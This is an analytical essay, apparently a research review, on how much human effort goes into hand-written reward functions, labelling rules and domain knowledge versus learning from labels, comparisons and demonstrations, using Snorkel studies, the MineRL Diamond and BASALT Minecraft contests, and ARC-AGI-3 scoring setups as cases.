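The amount of data matters too, because each extra example adds to the time needed for hand labelling but not to the time needed to write a function. Li, Wang and colleagues timed people on both jobs in *DALL* (2026). Nine participants labelled texts by hand, nine wrote Snorkel functions, and nine used a new tool in which people define functions without code and a language model suggests improvements. On 370 restaurant reviews, hand labelling was clearly more accurate in the end than Snorkel and about as accurate as the new tool. With 10,000 texts,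 there wasn't enough time to label everything by hand, and the new tool reached 85% accuracy much faster than the alternatives. Another nine participants, who kept their functions from the reviews, reached high accuracy even sooner.

### Writing a reward or comparing clips

Reward functions offer a similar choice between writing and teaching. Christiano and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a blog post about the same work, the researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the trick. In mathematical notation it reads

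$$r = b\,(1 + 0.3h + 0.1v + 0.05s)$$

where b measures backward rotation, h height, v how hard the joints push in the direction they are moving, and s backward movement. It worked, but OpenAI describes the resulting backflip as "a lot less elegant" than the one learned from comparisons.

This is the best-known example of comparisons beating a written reward, but it is a weak test because the researchers tested only one trick, did not score elegance, and gave the comparisons themselves. Neither the two hours nor the one hour includes the work of building the system that learns from comparisons, though people can reuse that system for other tasks.

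Comparison labels can also reflect written rules. For the standard robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues hired contractors and gave them a guide. The instructions for the one-legged robot were to prefer the clip in which it moved further right and to use height as the tiebreaker, which is close to a reward function in English. For a four-legged robot, the guide put standing upright first, and the robot learned better from the contractors' labels than from simulated labels based on the true reward. The researchers credit that instruction, so some of the improvement came from the designers' effort.

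*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) reports later experiments in which a program, instead of a person, used the written backflip reward to answer comparison questions. Nobody had to watch any clips, but the experiments still relied on the hours spent writing the reward.

Two hours may also be a poor guide to how long a reward takes to write, because the writer can think the reward is finished when it isn't. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 experts, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then gave 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning an hour each to write a reward for a small grid world. The program has to avoid being hungry for as long as possible, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The reward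 consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Even so, 53% of them submitted a reward that described the wrong task for at least some positions of the food and water. One reward made it best to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants had judged how good each situation was without considering that the program adds up rewards over time and may collect a small one indefinitely.

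Many participants had also fitted the reward to one learning algorithm. Twenty-two participants tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Of these, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. A team that later changes its algorithm may therefore have to redo some of the reward design.

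Booth and colleagues had no second group giving comparisons for an hour, so their study can't show which method is better. Rewards learned from comparisons can fail in a similar way. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points in Pong without learning to score. A fair trial would randomly assign people to spend an hour either writing rewards or giving comparisons, then test the resulting rewards with several algorithms and layouts.

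### When AI systems write the rules

Language models can now write reward functions and labelling functions for very little money. *R²E* (2026) describes a system that writes and improves a reward function for about $0.14 in fees. In *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation* (2026), a model helps write labelling functions, and labelling 1,000 examples costs between half a cent and 13 cents. A person working at the speed of Snorkel's online workers would take 2.8 hours to label 1,000 examples.

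People still have to say what they want and check that they got it. Some reward-writing systems need a person to define a measure of success for each task, which *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) aims to automate. In *ENPIRE* (2026), an AI agent builds a reward that detects whether a robot has fastened a zip tie, but people record a few minutes of successes and failures and specify how accurate and fast the detector must be. In *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes several rewards, people judge videos of the results, and the model uses their judgments to write better rewards. This method combines designer and teaching effort, as the winners of the first Minecraft contest did.

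The human work that remains when a system writes the rewards can make a large difference. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), such a system produced an acceptable driver for a racing game in all 10 runs with human feedback and in 3 of 10 without it. *PCGRLLM* (2025), which studies game level generation, found that human-written rewards did better on tasks with several conditional goals, while AI-written rewards did better on tasks mainly about spatial layout.

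Few studies measure the remaining hours well. *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) proposes an experiment to compare human hours with calls to a language model, but its tenfold saving in design time is a prediction. *From Human Intent to In-Orbit Action* (2026) reports that an AI system for satellite networks cuts reward engineering from 48 hours to 4.5 per task, which is more than a tenfold saving. However, the text describes the manual work as taking one to two days. If those are eight-hour working days, the manual work takes 8 to 16 hours and the saving is between 1.8-fold and 3.6-fold. The 4.5 hours also include automated checks and a simulation, so they aren't all human time.

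Supervising an AI agent is hard to time because it consists of short messages and a lot of reading. *From Experiments to Decisions* (2026) estimates the human time behind 483 messages to coding agents at 6.8, 24.1 or 60.0 hours, depending mostly on how fast people are assumed to read and how much of each reply they are assumed to have read. *ACE-CaP-0* (2026) lets people help reset the scene at most ten times per task while an agent develops a robot program, which is easier to check. But resets for recording demonstrations don't count towards the ten, so the limit doesn't cap human time.

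*Silicon Language* (2026), on sharing skills between robots, gives development times but does not calculate a speedup, because the manual times cover building a skill from scratch, while the times for the new method cover adapting an existing skill. Reporting the times this way is more useful to a reader than a large ratio would have been.

Even an exact count of human hours would now miss much of the cost, because machines do work that people used to do. In Ngai and Yarowsky's figures, computing made up 2% of the hourly cost of annotation. Christiano and colleagues estimated $25 of computing and $36 of labour for an Atari game, so computing was about 40% of the total. When an AI writes the reward, the writing costs very little, but according to *R²E*, training a program on that reward costs several orders of magnitude more. Each new attempt at a reward needs another training run, so a method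 can save an engineer an afternoon but require dozens of runs.

The choice between rules and labels also affects how much computation is needed. *Refining Labeling Functions with Limited Labeled Data* (2025) found that a large language model could label examples accurately one by one, but that this took too much computation to be practical. Labelling functions take much less computation to run once a person or model has written them.

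A fair trial with AI help would therefore have to limit computing as well as human hours. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists what different AI models cost when they write robot programs. For 25 runs, the cheapest model cost $33 and used 599 hours of simulation, and the most expensive cost $417 and used 1,045 hours. If two teams each had ten hours of human time, and one used the cheapest model while the other used the most expensive, their efforts would be equal when measured in human hours.

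## Domain knowledge and competition rules that forbid it

A limit on hours does not limit how much domain knowledge people can build into a program, as the dish-rack team's rule about plates showed. In Minecraft, for example, a player who has the right materials and stands near a crafting table can make a wooden pickaxe with one command. A programmer who knows this can write it as a single if-then rule in a few minutes. A learning program has to find the command by trial and error, or from recordings in which people use it about once per game. The programmer's rule can raise the Minecraft score a lot, but it doesn't help with loading a dish rack.

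Some competition organisers have therefore tried to ban domain knowledge. One of the most thorough attempts was MineRL Diamond, a contest that ran from 2019 to 2021 at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

### The diamond task and its rules

The program starts with nothing in a random Minecraft world and has 15 minutes to get a diamond. It receives a small picture of the player's view and a list of the items it carries, and it chooses an action 20 times a second. To reach a diamond, it has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, dig stone, make a stone pickaxe, dig and smelt iron, and make an iron pickaxe. It earns points the first time it gets each of 12 items, from 1 for a log to 1,024 for the diamond, for a maximum of 1,571. A program that never makes the wooden pickaxe can't score more than 11, because digging stone requires one.

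Every team got the same recordings of people playing, which had more than 60 million frames, or about 830 hours at 20 frames a second. A program could also practise in the game for up to 8 million frames, or about 111 hours. Skipped frames counted toward this limit, so a team could not get more practice by having its program act less often.

The organisers also banned hand-written behaviour and *reward shaping*, which means adding extra rewards to steer what a program learns. Guss, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, illustrate the rules for the second year with examples like these:

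| Part of the program | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | A bonus for approaching tree-like objects | A bonus for reaching any new situation |
| Actions | A ready-made action such as "walk forward for 2 seconds" | Single actions, as the game provides them |
| Switching between skills | A switch that depends on whether the player holds a certain item | A switch that the program learns |
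| Pictures | A hand-written edge detector | Rescaling based on averages in the data |

To enforce the limits in the final round, the organisers accepted only training code from teams and ran it from scratch on fixed hardware. They deleted large files first, in case a team had hidden an already trained program among them. They also changed the game's textures and the way its actions worked, so that a program relying on a particular colour or command would probably fail.

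### How the organisers disguised the game

In the first year, teams could still choose actions by hand as long as the choice did not depend on what was happening in the game. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020), in *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, report that all the top nine teams cut down the list of actions, for example by removing those experts almost never used. This takes knowledge of Minecraft, and teams put a great deal of effort into it.

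From 2020 the organisers therefore hid what the actions and items were. Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe the method, which uses a randomised *autoencoder*. An autoencoder is a pair of neural networks: an encoder turns an input into a list of numbers, and a decoder turns the list back into the input. Here each list had 64 numbers between −1 and 1. The organisers trained one pair for actions and another for the list of items, in each case by minimising

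$$L = \mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\,d(f(g(y)),\,y) + H(g(y),\,Z)\,\big] + \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,H(f(z),\,X)\,\big]$$

For the action pair, X is the set of real actions and Z is the set of permitted lists. The encoder is g, the decoder is f, y is an action drawn from X, and z is a list drawn at random from Z. d measures how far the decoded action is from the original, so keeping it small means that no action gets lost. H is zero inside the given set and grows with distance outside it. The two H terms keep encoded actions within Z and make almost any list in Z decode to an action the game accepts.

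During play, the program output 64 numbers, which the decoder turned into a real action for the game to carry out, such as making planks. The other encoder then turned the game's new list of items into 64 more numbers, which the program received along with the picture. The organisers encoded the recordings of human players in the same way, so a program could still learn which numbers matched what people did in a certain situation. But a programmer could no longer write "if you have a log, make planks", because nothing showed which numbers meant a log or planks. The organisers made new codes for the final round, so copying useful numbers from the first round into the program would not help either.

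The disguise also created extra work for the teams. One team found that training directly on the encoded actions failed, so it sorted the human players' encoded actions into 150 groups by similarity and had its program choose among the groups. Many teams did something similar. This sorting requires no knowledge of Minecraft, but it is still designer effort, and some of that effort went into overcoming a difficulty that the organisers had added.

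### Knowledge that remained

Guss and colleagues write that the disguise completely prevented teams from shaping actions and engineering features, but they acknowledge that teams could still use their knowledge of Minecraft to choose a method. Many teams used a *hierarchical* method, which splits a task into stages and trains a separate part of the program for each. This is a natural choice for someone who knows that players need wood before stone and stone before iron.

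Mao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe an entry of this kind in *SEIHAI*. They split the task into five stages that follow the order of the items. To train the tree-chopping stage, they cut each recording off at the point where the player first made planks. For the stage that makes a wooden pickaxe, they left out the pictures, since making things depends only on what the player carries. In the stage that makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace, the program picks at random from a short list of useful actions, because the order doesn't matter and it will eventually make both.

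All of these choices rely on knowing Minecraft, and the rules allowed them. The rules did require the switch between stages to be learned, so the team trained it on the recordings. A designer could no longer write "now dig for stone" into the finished program, but could still divide up the training so that the program learned to do it.

The organisers left the images undisguised to encourage methods that learn from them. They also built some knowledge of Minecraft into the task by awarding points for each item along the route to the diamond. Every team had this help, so it doesn't favour any entry, but a method that did well here might struggle on a task where nobody has listed the steps.

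### What enforcement cost

A computer can check the limits on practice and training time, but a person has to read the code to find out whether it contains knowledge of Minecraft. In 2019 this took the review committee more hours than expected. Milani and colleagues also report that teams asked many questions about the rule. They asked in several places, so the organisers answered some questions more than once and had no single full answer to point to.

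Despite the disguise, the organisers still checked training and evaluation code by hand in both rounds in 2021, asked teams to explain doubtful cases and disqualified teams that broke the rules.

Even so, the checks missed a serious case. The original winner of the 2020 contest scored 72.51, compared with 39.55 for the SEIHAI entry. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) report in a footnote to *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the organisers later disqualified the original winner for breaking the rules, but they don't say which rule. By then, Guss and colleagues had described the disqualified entry as the winner in their account of the contest.

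The disqualification also makes the contest appear to show more progress. The best restricted entry in 2021 scored 76.97. Kanervisto and colleagues find a large improvement because they compare this with 39.55, which it nearly doubles. Compared with 72.51, the gain would have been 6%.

It is also hard to tell how much the disguise lowered scores. The top nine final scores averaged 25.84 in 2019 and 16.42 in 2020, or about 8.4 without the disqualified entry. Hand-shaped actions may have raised scores a lot in the first year. But the organisers also cut training from six days to four, and teams made fewer submissions in 2020, which Guss and colleagues attribute partly to the pandemic.

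### The same teams under two sets of rules

By 2021 the organisers thought the restrictions were keeping out everyone except experts in reinforcement learning. They added a track with almost no restrictions, where teams could write rules for their agents, see the real names of actions and items, train on any hardware for as long as they liked, and submit a finished program. Several teams entered both tracks.

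| | Free track | Restricted track, first round | Restricted track, final round |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinOrGoHome | 646 | 11 | 23 |
| X3 | 442 | 68 | 77 |
| Average of the top three entries | 479.3 | 48.5 | 38.1 |

The top three teams in the free track scored about ten times as much as the top three in the restricted track's first round. The ranking changed too. WinOrGoHome won the free track comfortably, but X3 scored more than three times as much as WinOrGoHome in the restricted final. Someone who saw only one track's results would misjudge which team does better under the other track's rules.

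The scoring exaggerates these ratios, because each item is worth roughly as much as all the earlier ones combined. WinOrGoHome's free entry found a diamond in 21 of 100 games, and those 21 games contributed about 330 points to its average of 646. Still, no entry in any earlier MineRL contest had obtained a diamond, so the free track clearly produced better players.

Some of the gap surely reflects the value of domain knowledge. Kanervisto and colleagues found that restricted entries often failed to obtain the wooden pickaxe, while the best free entry did not. X3's free entry followed hand-written rules at every stage except chopping trees, which it learned. Finding a tree and walking up to it is hard to write as a rule, and learning worked better there.

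But the free track also lifted the limit on practice. WinOrGoHome gave its program 20 useful actions and a more detailed reward, and trained it on 2.5 billion frames. That is about four years of continuous play, more than 300 times what the restricted track allowed. The two tracks also differed in hardware, whether the organisers retrained the entry, and the methods teams chose. The 623-point gap between WinOrGoHome's two final scores combines the effects of all these differences.

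To isolate the effect of domain knowledge, the team would have to train its free entry with only 8 million frames, and a version without the hand-written parts with 2.5 billion. If the free entry still did well, domain knowledge would explain most of its performance. If the version without hand-written parts matched the original free entry, more training could have replaced that knowledge. Kanervisto and colleagues report neither run. They also give no working hours for either track, so readers can't tell how long the hand-written parts took.

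### Chollet's argument about skill

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues against judging systems by skill alone. A designer can reach almost any level of skill on a fixed task by building in enough knowledge or providing enough practice, so a high score doesn't show that a system is good at learning. Chollet proposes measuring how efficiently a system turns built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. By this measure, if two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled across a range of new tasks is more intelligent.

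WinOrGoHome's free entry used both routes, so by this standard its score of 646 is weaker evidence of learning ability than X3's 77, although it is the better result for someone who just wants diamonds.

Domain knowledge is hard to measure. In Chollet's formal definition, it is roughly the share of the shortest program for a task that the system already contains before it starts learning. No general procedure can find that shortest program, so nobody can calculate the share for a real entry. Test designers have to try to hold knowledge constant instead, as the MineRL organisers did with their bans and disguise.

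The ARC-AGI tests, which grew out of Chollet's paper, rely on new tasks instead. ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 version, consists of small games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The games assume only basic ideas, such as objects and counting. The organisers keep the games used for official scores private, so programmers can't write rules for them in advance. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs compared with ordinary people, so it takes some account of experience.

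### One model, two ARC-AGI-3 scores

Even when the tasks are hidden, the software around a model can greatly change its score. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the same model scored 70.3% on the standard setup.

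ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests and that Chollet co-founded, explained the difference when it tested the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using its earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 98.6% on the adapted one with the same reasoning setting. The adapted run cost about $17,300, compared with $26,100 for the standard run. With a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% on the standard setup and 98.0% on the adapted one.

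As ARC Prize describes it, the adaptation contains no facts about the games, so it isn't domain knowledge in the sense of the pickaxe rule. It is designer effort, mostly spent once, because the same features work for every game. The adaptation changes how much of the model's own experience in a game is still available to it a few moves later, so the 30-point difference between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores doesn't measure how much it knew about the games.

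The choice of setup can also change the order of the models. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% on that setup and 97.5% with an adapted one. Comparing Argon's adapted score with Fable's standard score would reverse their order.

ARC Prize reports the two kinds of result separately because the standard setup compares models through the same minimal interface, while the adapted one measures what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. I think the adapted setup is closer to how people take the test in one respect, because a human player doesn't lose their train of thought between moves. But a shared interface is still the better basis for comparing companies, since otherwise part of the score reflects who built the better memory features.

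### The case for using what designers know

A ban on domain knowledge makes little sense for someone with a particular job to do. The canteen team, for example, has no reason to make its robot learn the rule about plates from demonstrations. Guss and colleagues agree about fields such as robotics and self-driving, where they consider a working solution more useful than any resulting improvement in algorithms. They defend the ban for video games, where few people need the solution itself.

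Researchers also have a reason to allow hand-written rules. If every entry has to learn everything, a contest can't reveal that a few rules would have done better. Kanervisto and colleagues think the free track gave a fairer comparison between programmed and learned behaviour. They mention similar results from a contest in the game NetHack, where programs with hand-written rules beat learning programs by a considerable margin.

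The usual objection to hand-written rules, that they have to be rewritten for each task, matters only if writing them takes a lot of time. If 1,000 tasks each needed one rule that took ten minutes to write, the total would be 167 hours, a fifth of the playing time in the MineRL recordings. Hand-written knowledge would then cover many tasks with little effort. It would not if most tasks are more like finding a tree, where a programmer could spend weeks and still do worse than a learning program. MineRL Diamond had only one task and didn't record hours, so it doesn't show which kind of task is more common.

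Kanervisto and colleagues recommend running an unrestricted track alongside a restricted one, with larger prizes for the restricted track. That would serve both purposes, though both tracks should have the same practice limit if the aim is to measure how much the domain knowledge helped. Neither track would limit the hours people spend, whereas BASALT, the sister contest in 2021, capped the hours of human feedback but not of engineering.

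## The BASALT competition: capped feedback hours and uncapped engineering

BASALT ran at NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022 with the same four Minecraft tasks each year. Unlike MineRL Diamond, its tasks had no points for a program to collect. Entrants got a short English description of what their program should do, and people judged the results.

In the cave task, the program has to find a cave and stop once inside. In the waterfall task, it has to build a waterfall and then photograph it. In the pen task, it has to build an animal pen next to a village house, with two animals of the same kind inside. In the house task, it has to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. The organisers chose these tasks because a phrase such as "in the style of the village" is hard to turn into a reward function.

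### How people scored the entries

Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the scoring worked. A paid contractor watched two videos of different programs attempting the same task in the same world and chose the one that did better. The organisers collected thousands of these choices and fed them into TrueSkill, a rating system for games, which estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. They then rescaled the skill estimates for each task:

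$$z = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

Here x is a program's estimated skill, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of x across the entries. A team's final score is its average z over the four tasks. The organisers always divided by at least 1 because σ is tiny when all entries do about equally badly, and dividing by it would turn small chance differences into large differences in score.

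A score of zero therefore means "average for this year's entries", and scores from different years can't be compared.

### What the limits covered

Teams could use almost any method. Shah and colleagues explain in their contest proposal that the real world doesn't restrict how people build AI systems, so the contest shouldn't either. The main restriction was that teams couldn't take extra data from the Minecraft simulator, such as the distance to the nearest tree, even for training. People who build real systems usually have no perfect simulator that could give them such data.

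The rules also limited training to four days of computing and ten hours of live feedback (given by people while the program trains) for all four tasks together. The organisers enforced these limits by retraining the top entries, for which contractors would supply any live feedback the code required. Scores came from the programs teams submitted, and the retrained copies served only to catch cheating.

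Shah and colleagues wanted the limits to keep retraining affordable and to encourage efficient use of feedback. They also didn't want the contest to go to whoever trained the largest network with the most human feedback. But the limits left out most of the human work:

| Human work | Limit |
|---|---|
| Live feedback | 10 hours for all four tasks |
| Labels and demonstrations a team makes beforehand | No limit on hours, but at most 30 MB of files |
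| The organisers' demonstrations | None, and free to every team |
| Writing rules, choosing settings, watching test videos | None |

The 30 MB limit applied in both years. An organiser's reply in the 2021 forum thread *Is it allowed to access provided demonstrations during inference?* quotes it from the rules. The limit kept out large datasets and private pretrained models, but it hardly restricted labels. The retraining machine already held the organisers' demonstrations, so a team that labelled frames from them had to upload only the labels. At a generous 30 bytes per frame, 30 MB holds labels for a million frames, which would take 278 hours to produce at one frame a second.

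The rules also made live feedback harder to use than labels made beforehand. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, required an interface that contractors could use after reading at most ten pages of instructions. It warned that a program might wait a few hours for a contractor, and that contractors might struggle to play Minecraft over a remote connection. Teams that labelled their own data beforehand avoided these problems. The organisers could hardly have capped that work in the same way, because they could measure live feedback by rerunning the code, but not the time someone had spent on a file of labels.

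### A forecast about hand-written rules

In 2021, a commenter on an online forum objected that hand-written rules made the contest less interesting. Rohin Shah, the lead organiser, replied that people who deploy real systems know the task in advance. The organisers didn't want to ban hand-written rules when those people could use them.

Shah also predicted that hand-written rewards and rules would not perform well unless someone spent a very large amount of time on them. In that case, it would have been faster to build a system that learns, for example from demonstrations. He was less confident about rules than about rewards. The organisers had considered how they might solve the tasks by hand, and had dropped a couple of candidate tasks as a result. A commenter was still doubtful, and said the waterfall task could be solved without any machine learning, though only with a massive amount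 of work.

Someone else asked whether researchers who later used the tasks as a benchmark would have to disclose how much task-specific feedback they had used. Shah thought they probably wouldn't. He expected nearly all papers in the near future to use only task-specific feedback, so requiring disclosure wasn't worth the trouble. Readers should also be able to work out the amount from any paper detailed enough for others to repeat the work.

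### KAIROS and the waterfall

The 2021 winner, a four-person team called KAIROS, relied heavily on hand-written rules. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) describes the team's entry, a hybrid system built around a state machine. A state machine is a program that works through a fixed set of stages and moves on when a condition is met.

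The conditions came mostly from a neural network that detected whether the current frame showed, for example, a cave, animals or open ground. People labelled 81,888 frames from the organisers' demonstrations to train and test this network. A second network learned to move around from the demonstrations, and people wrote almost everything else by hand.

In the waterfall task, the program wanders until the first network reports that it is at the top of a mountain. It then follows a script: place some blocks to gain height, look down, pour out the water, walk forward, turn around and take the picture. For the pen and the house, it finds open ground and repeats the recorded actions of a human player. The team also looked up the game's walking speed, 4.317 metres per second, and used it to estimate the program's position from its own movements, since the rules forbade reading the position from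 the simulator. (The estimate drifted whenever the program got stuck behind something.)

The scores show where this worked:

| Team | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average | Average without waterfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 | 0.67 | −0.05 |
| Obsidian | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| NotYourRL | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
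| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 | −0.21 | −0.14 |

KAIROS won because of its score on the waterfall task, the one the commenter had named. Without that task, the team would have come fourth, with a score close to the baseline's. Obsidian and NotYourRL, whose programs learned from demonstrations, did much better than KAIROS at finding caves and penning animals.

The order of the top three is also uncertain. Shah and colleagues estimate that a program's skill on one task is typically uncertain by about 0.7. If the errors on the four tasks are independent, its average over all four is uncertain by up to 0.35, but only 0.12 separates first place from third. The organisers say another round of judging might have ranked the three differently.

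In 2021, the forecast was wrong about one task and roughly right about the others. We need the team's hours to judge whether the rules took longer to write than a learning system would have taken to build.

### How long the labels and rules took

Goecks and colleagues report no hours for labelling or engineering. The closest thing to a figure comes from an interview with team member David Watkins. According to Young (2022), in *Columbia Engineering Students Win 1st Place in NeurIPS Minecraft Challenge*, the four worked on the system for three months and made 88,000 annotations on more than 200 videos. (A frame could have several labels, which may explain why this is more than 81,888.)

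The labelling time has to be estimated. The team built a tool in which one key press labels a frame and brings up the next:

| Assumed time per frame | Total labelling time |
|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 11 hours |
| 1 second | 23 hours |
| 3 seconds | 68 hours |

The labelling probably took more than ten hours, since finishing 81,888 frames in that time would have meant labelling one every 0.44 seconds. People may be able to work that fast through long stretches in which nothing changes, and more than half of the labels were "none", for frames with nothing relevant in view. But 81,888 frames come to only about 20 seconds of play per video, so the team probably skipped many frames, which would have made the labelled ones less alike.

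The ten-hour limit didn't apply to these labels because it covered only live feedback, which Shah and colleagues report none of the top teams used. A reader of the KAIROS paper could easily think the limit did apply, because the paper mentions the ten-hour allowance shortly before describing the "additional human feedback" behind the labels. The limit was partly meant to stop the team with the most human feedback from winning, but the team that came first used none of the allowance and, according to Watkins, embraced human data while others tried to avoid it.

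Engineering probably took longer than labelling. Four people each working five hours a week for three months would put in about 260 hours, or about 2,080 if they worked full time. Nobody has published comparable figures for Obsidian, so the second half of Shah's forecast can't be tested on the 2021 results. He also expected that readers could work out the amount of feedback, and he was half right, because the KAIROS paper gives an exact number of labels but the labelling could have taken 11 hours or 68.

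### What the KAIROS comparison measures

After the contest, the team tested how much the learned and hand-written parts each contributed. Seven judges made 268 comparisons between videos of four kinds of player. The scores below are TrueSkill ratings averaged over the tasks, with standard deviations.

| Player | Navigation | Labelled classifier and hand-written stages | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
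| Behaviour cloning (direct imitation) | Learned | No | 20.3 ± 1.8 |
| "Engineered" | Random, written by hand | Yes | 24.2 ± 1.5 |
| Hybrid, as entered | Learned | Yes | 25.5 ± 1.4 |
| Human | – | – | 32.6 ± 1.9 |

Despite its name, the "engineered" version still used the network trained on the labelled frames. It differed from the hybrid only in moving around at random instead of using the learned navigation. Comparing the two therefore measures the value of learned navigation, which appears to be small. The gap is 1.3 points, while the combined uncertainty of the two ratings is about 2. On the house task, the version that moved at random did better.

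Goecks and colleagues describe the hybrid's rating as 5.3% higher than the engineered version's and 25.6% higher than behaviour cloning's. These percentages mean little because TrueSkill ratings have no natural zero.

The 5.2-point gap between the hybrid and behaviour cloning is better supported because it is more than twice its uncertainty. Much of it again comes from the waterfall task, where the hybrid led by 11.4 points, compared with 0.8 in the cave task. The hybrid also beat the human players on the waterfall task, but some of them had been unable or unwilling to do it as described.

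But the two methods didn't receive equal effort. Behaviour cloning had only the organisers' demonstrations, while the hybrid also had 81,888 labels and months of design. A fairer test would have given behaviour cloning the same extra hours. If labelling took 23 hours, the same time would have been enough to record more than 800 new demonstrations, since contractors who recorded the same tasks for the 2022 contest averaged 99 seconds per demonstration. The organisers had supplied 40 to 80 per task, or at most 320 in total. Nobody knows how well behaviour cloning would have done with three or four times the data.

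The experiment also had no version with the hand-written stages but without the classifier trained on labels, so it can't separate the value of the labels from the value of the rules.

### Two teams without extra labels

Obsidian came second and used no human input beyond the supplied demonstrations. Its algorithm, IQ-Learn, uses the demonstrators' choices to estimate how good each action is in the long run. Unlike direct copying of the demonstrators, it also practises in the game and takes the consequences of its actions into account. The team added a memory to its program so that, after making a waterfall, it could stay nearby and end the task instead of walking away.

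The team used the same method for all four tasks, changing only a few settings such as the list of usable items, network size and training time. They built in some domain knowledge, including a rule that the program may end a task only when it is confident enough, but far less than a separate script for each task would require.

The two teams' entries differ in how much designer effort a new task would require, and this matters more than the 0.06 points between them. For a fifth task, Obsidian would have needed new demonstrations and some adjustment. KAIROS would have needed a new script and perhaps new kinds of label, though it designed its labels to be useful across tasks. Most of Obsidian's designer effort was one-off, including some spent developing IQ-Learn before the contest, while a KAIROS-style entry repeats more of its effort for each new task. The contest always used the same four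 tasks, so it couldn't reward Obsidian for needing less new work per task. One very good script was enough to win, although the organisers had hoped that scoring four tasks together would discourage task-specific rules.

NotYourRL planned to collect human comparisons but ran out of time, so the team generated comparisons with fixed rules, such as always ranking clips of people above clips of the program and later clips above earlier ones. The resulting reward model predicted these preferences with over 80% accuracy but didn't visibly improve the program's behaviour, so the team submitted a version trained only on demonstrations. None of the top three entries used live feedback, although the competition was about learning from human feedback.

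### The second year

For 2022 the organisers made learning much easier by supplying a model that OpenAI had already trained to play Minecraft, along with far more demonstrations. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports over 600 hours of demonstrations. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) gives a later count of 361 hours, which matches the 26 million recorded frames. The files take up 651 gigabytes, which may be where the larger number came from. By either count, the demonstrations contained at least 36 times as many hours of human work as the limit on live feedback allowed.

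Hand-written rules stayed legal. AIcrowd's *Challenge Rules* even give "hardcoded rules to move the player around" as an example of what teams could use.

| Entry | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoUp (first) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' imitation baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
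| KAIROS (ninth) | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| Two expert players | 1.94, 2.52 | 1.94, 2.42 | 2.52, 2.46 | 2.28, 2.34 | 2.17, 2.43 |

GoUp won with much the same approach KAIROS had used the year before. It adapted the pretrained model to walk around, trained networks on hand-labelled images to recognise its targets, and scripted the rest. The house-building script had separate routines for pillars, walls and doors, and lined up the player using straight edges in the picture.

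GoUp's 25,750 images were less than a third of the KAIROS total, but they may have taken longer to label. About 14,000 of them trained networks that locate caves or animals within the picture, which usually requires someone to draw a box around each cave or animal. The actual labelling speeds are unknown, but at ten seconds per boxed image and one second for any other image, GoUp's labelling would have taken 42 hours, against 23 for KAIROS at one second per frame.

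UniTeam's program looked for the moment in the demonstrations most similar to its current situation and copied what the person did next. According to Milani and colleagues, this needed no new labels. In both years, a heavily scripted entry won and an entry that learned from the supplied demonstrations came second, but the gap between them was ten times as wide in 2022.

These results count against the forecast. With 361 hours of demonstrations and a pretrained model, the organisers' imitation baseline finished far behind GoUp's scripts. UniTeam used the same material more inventively and closed less than half the gap. No one who tried learning from demonstrations in that contest found it a quicker way to reach GoUp's level.

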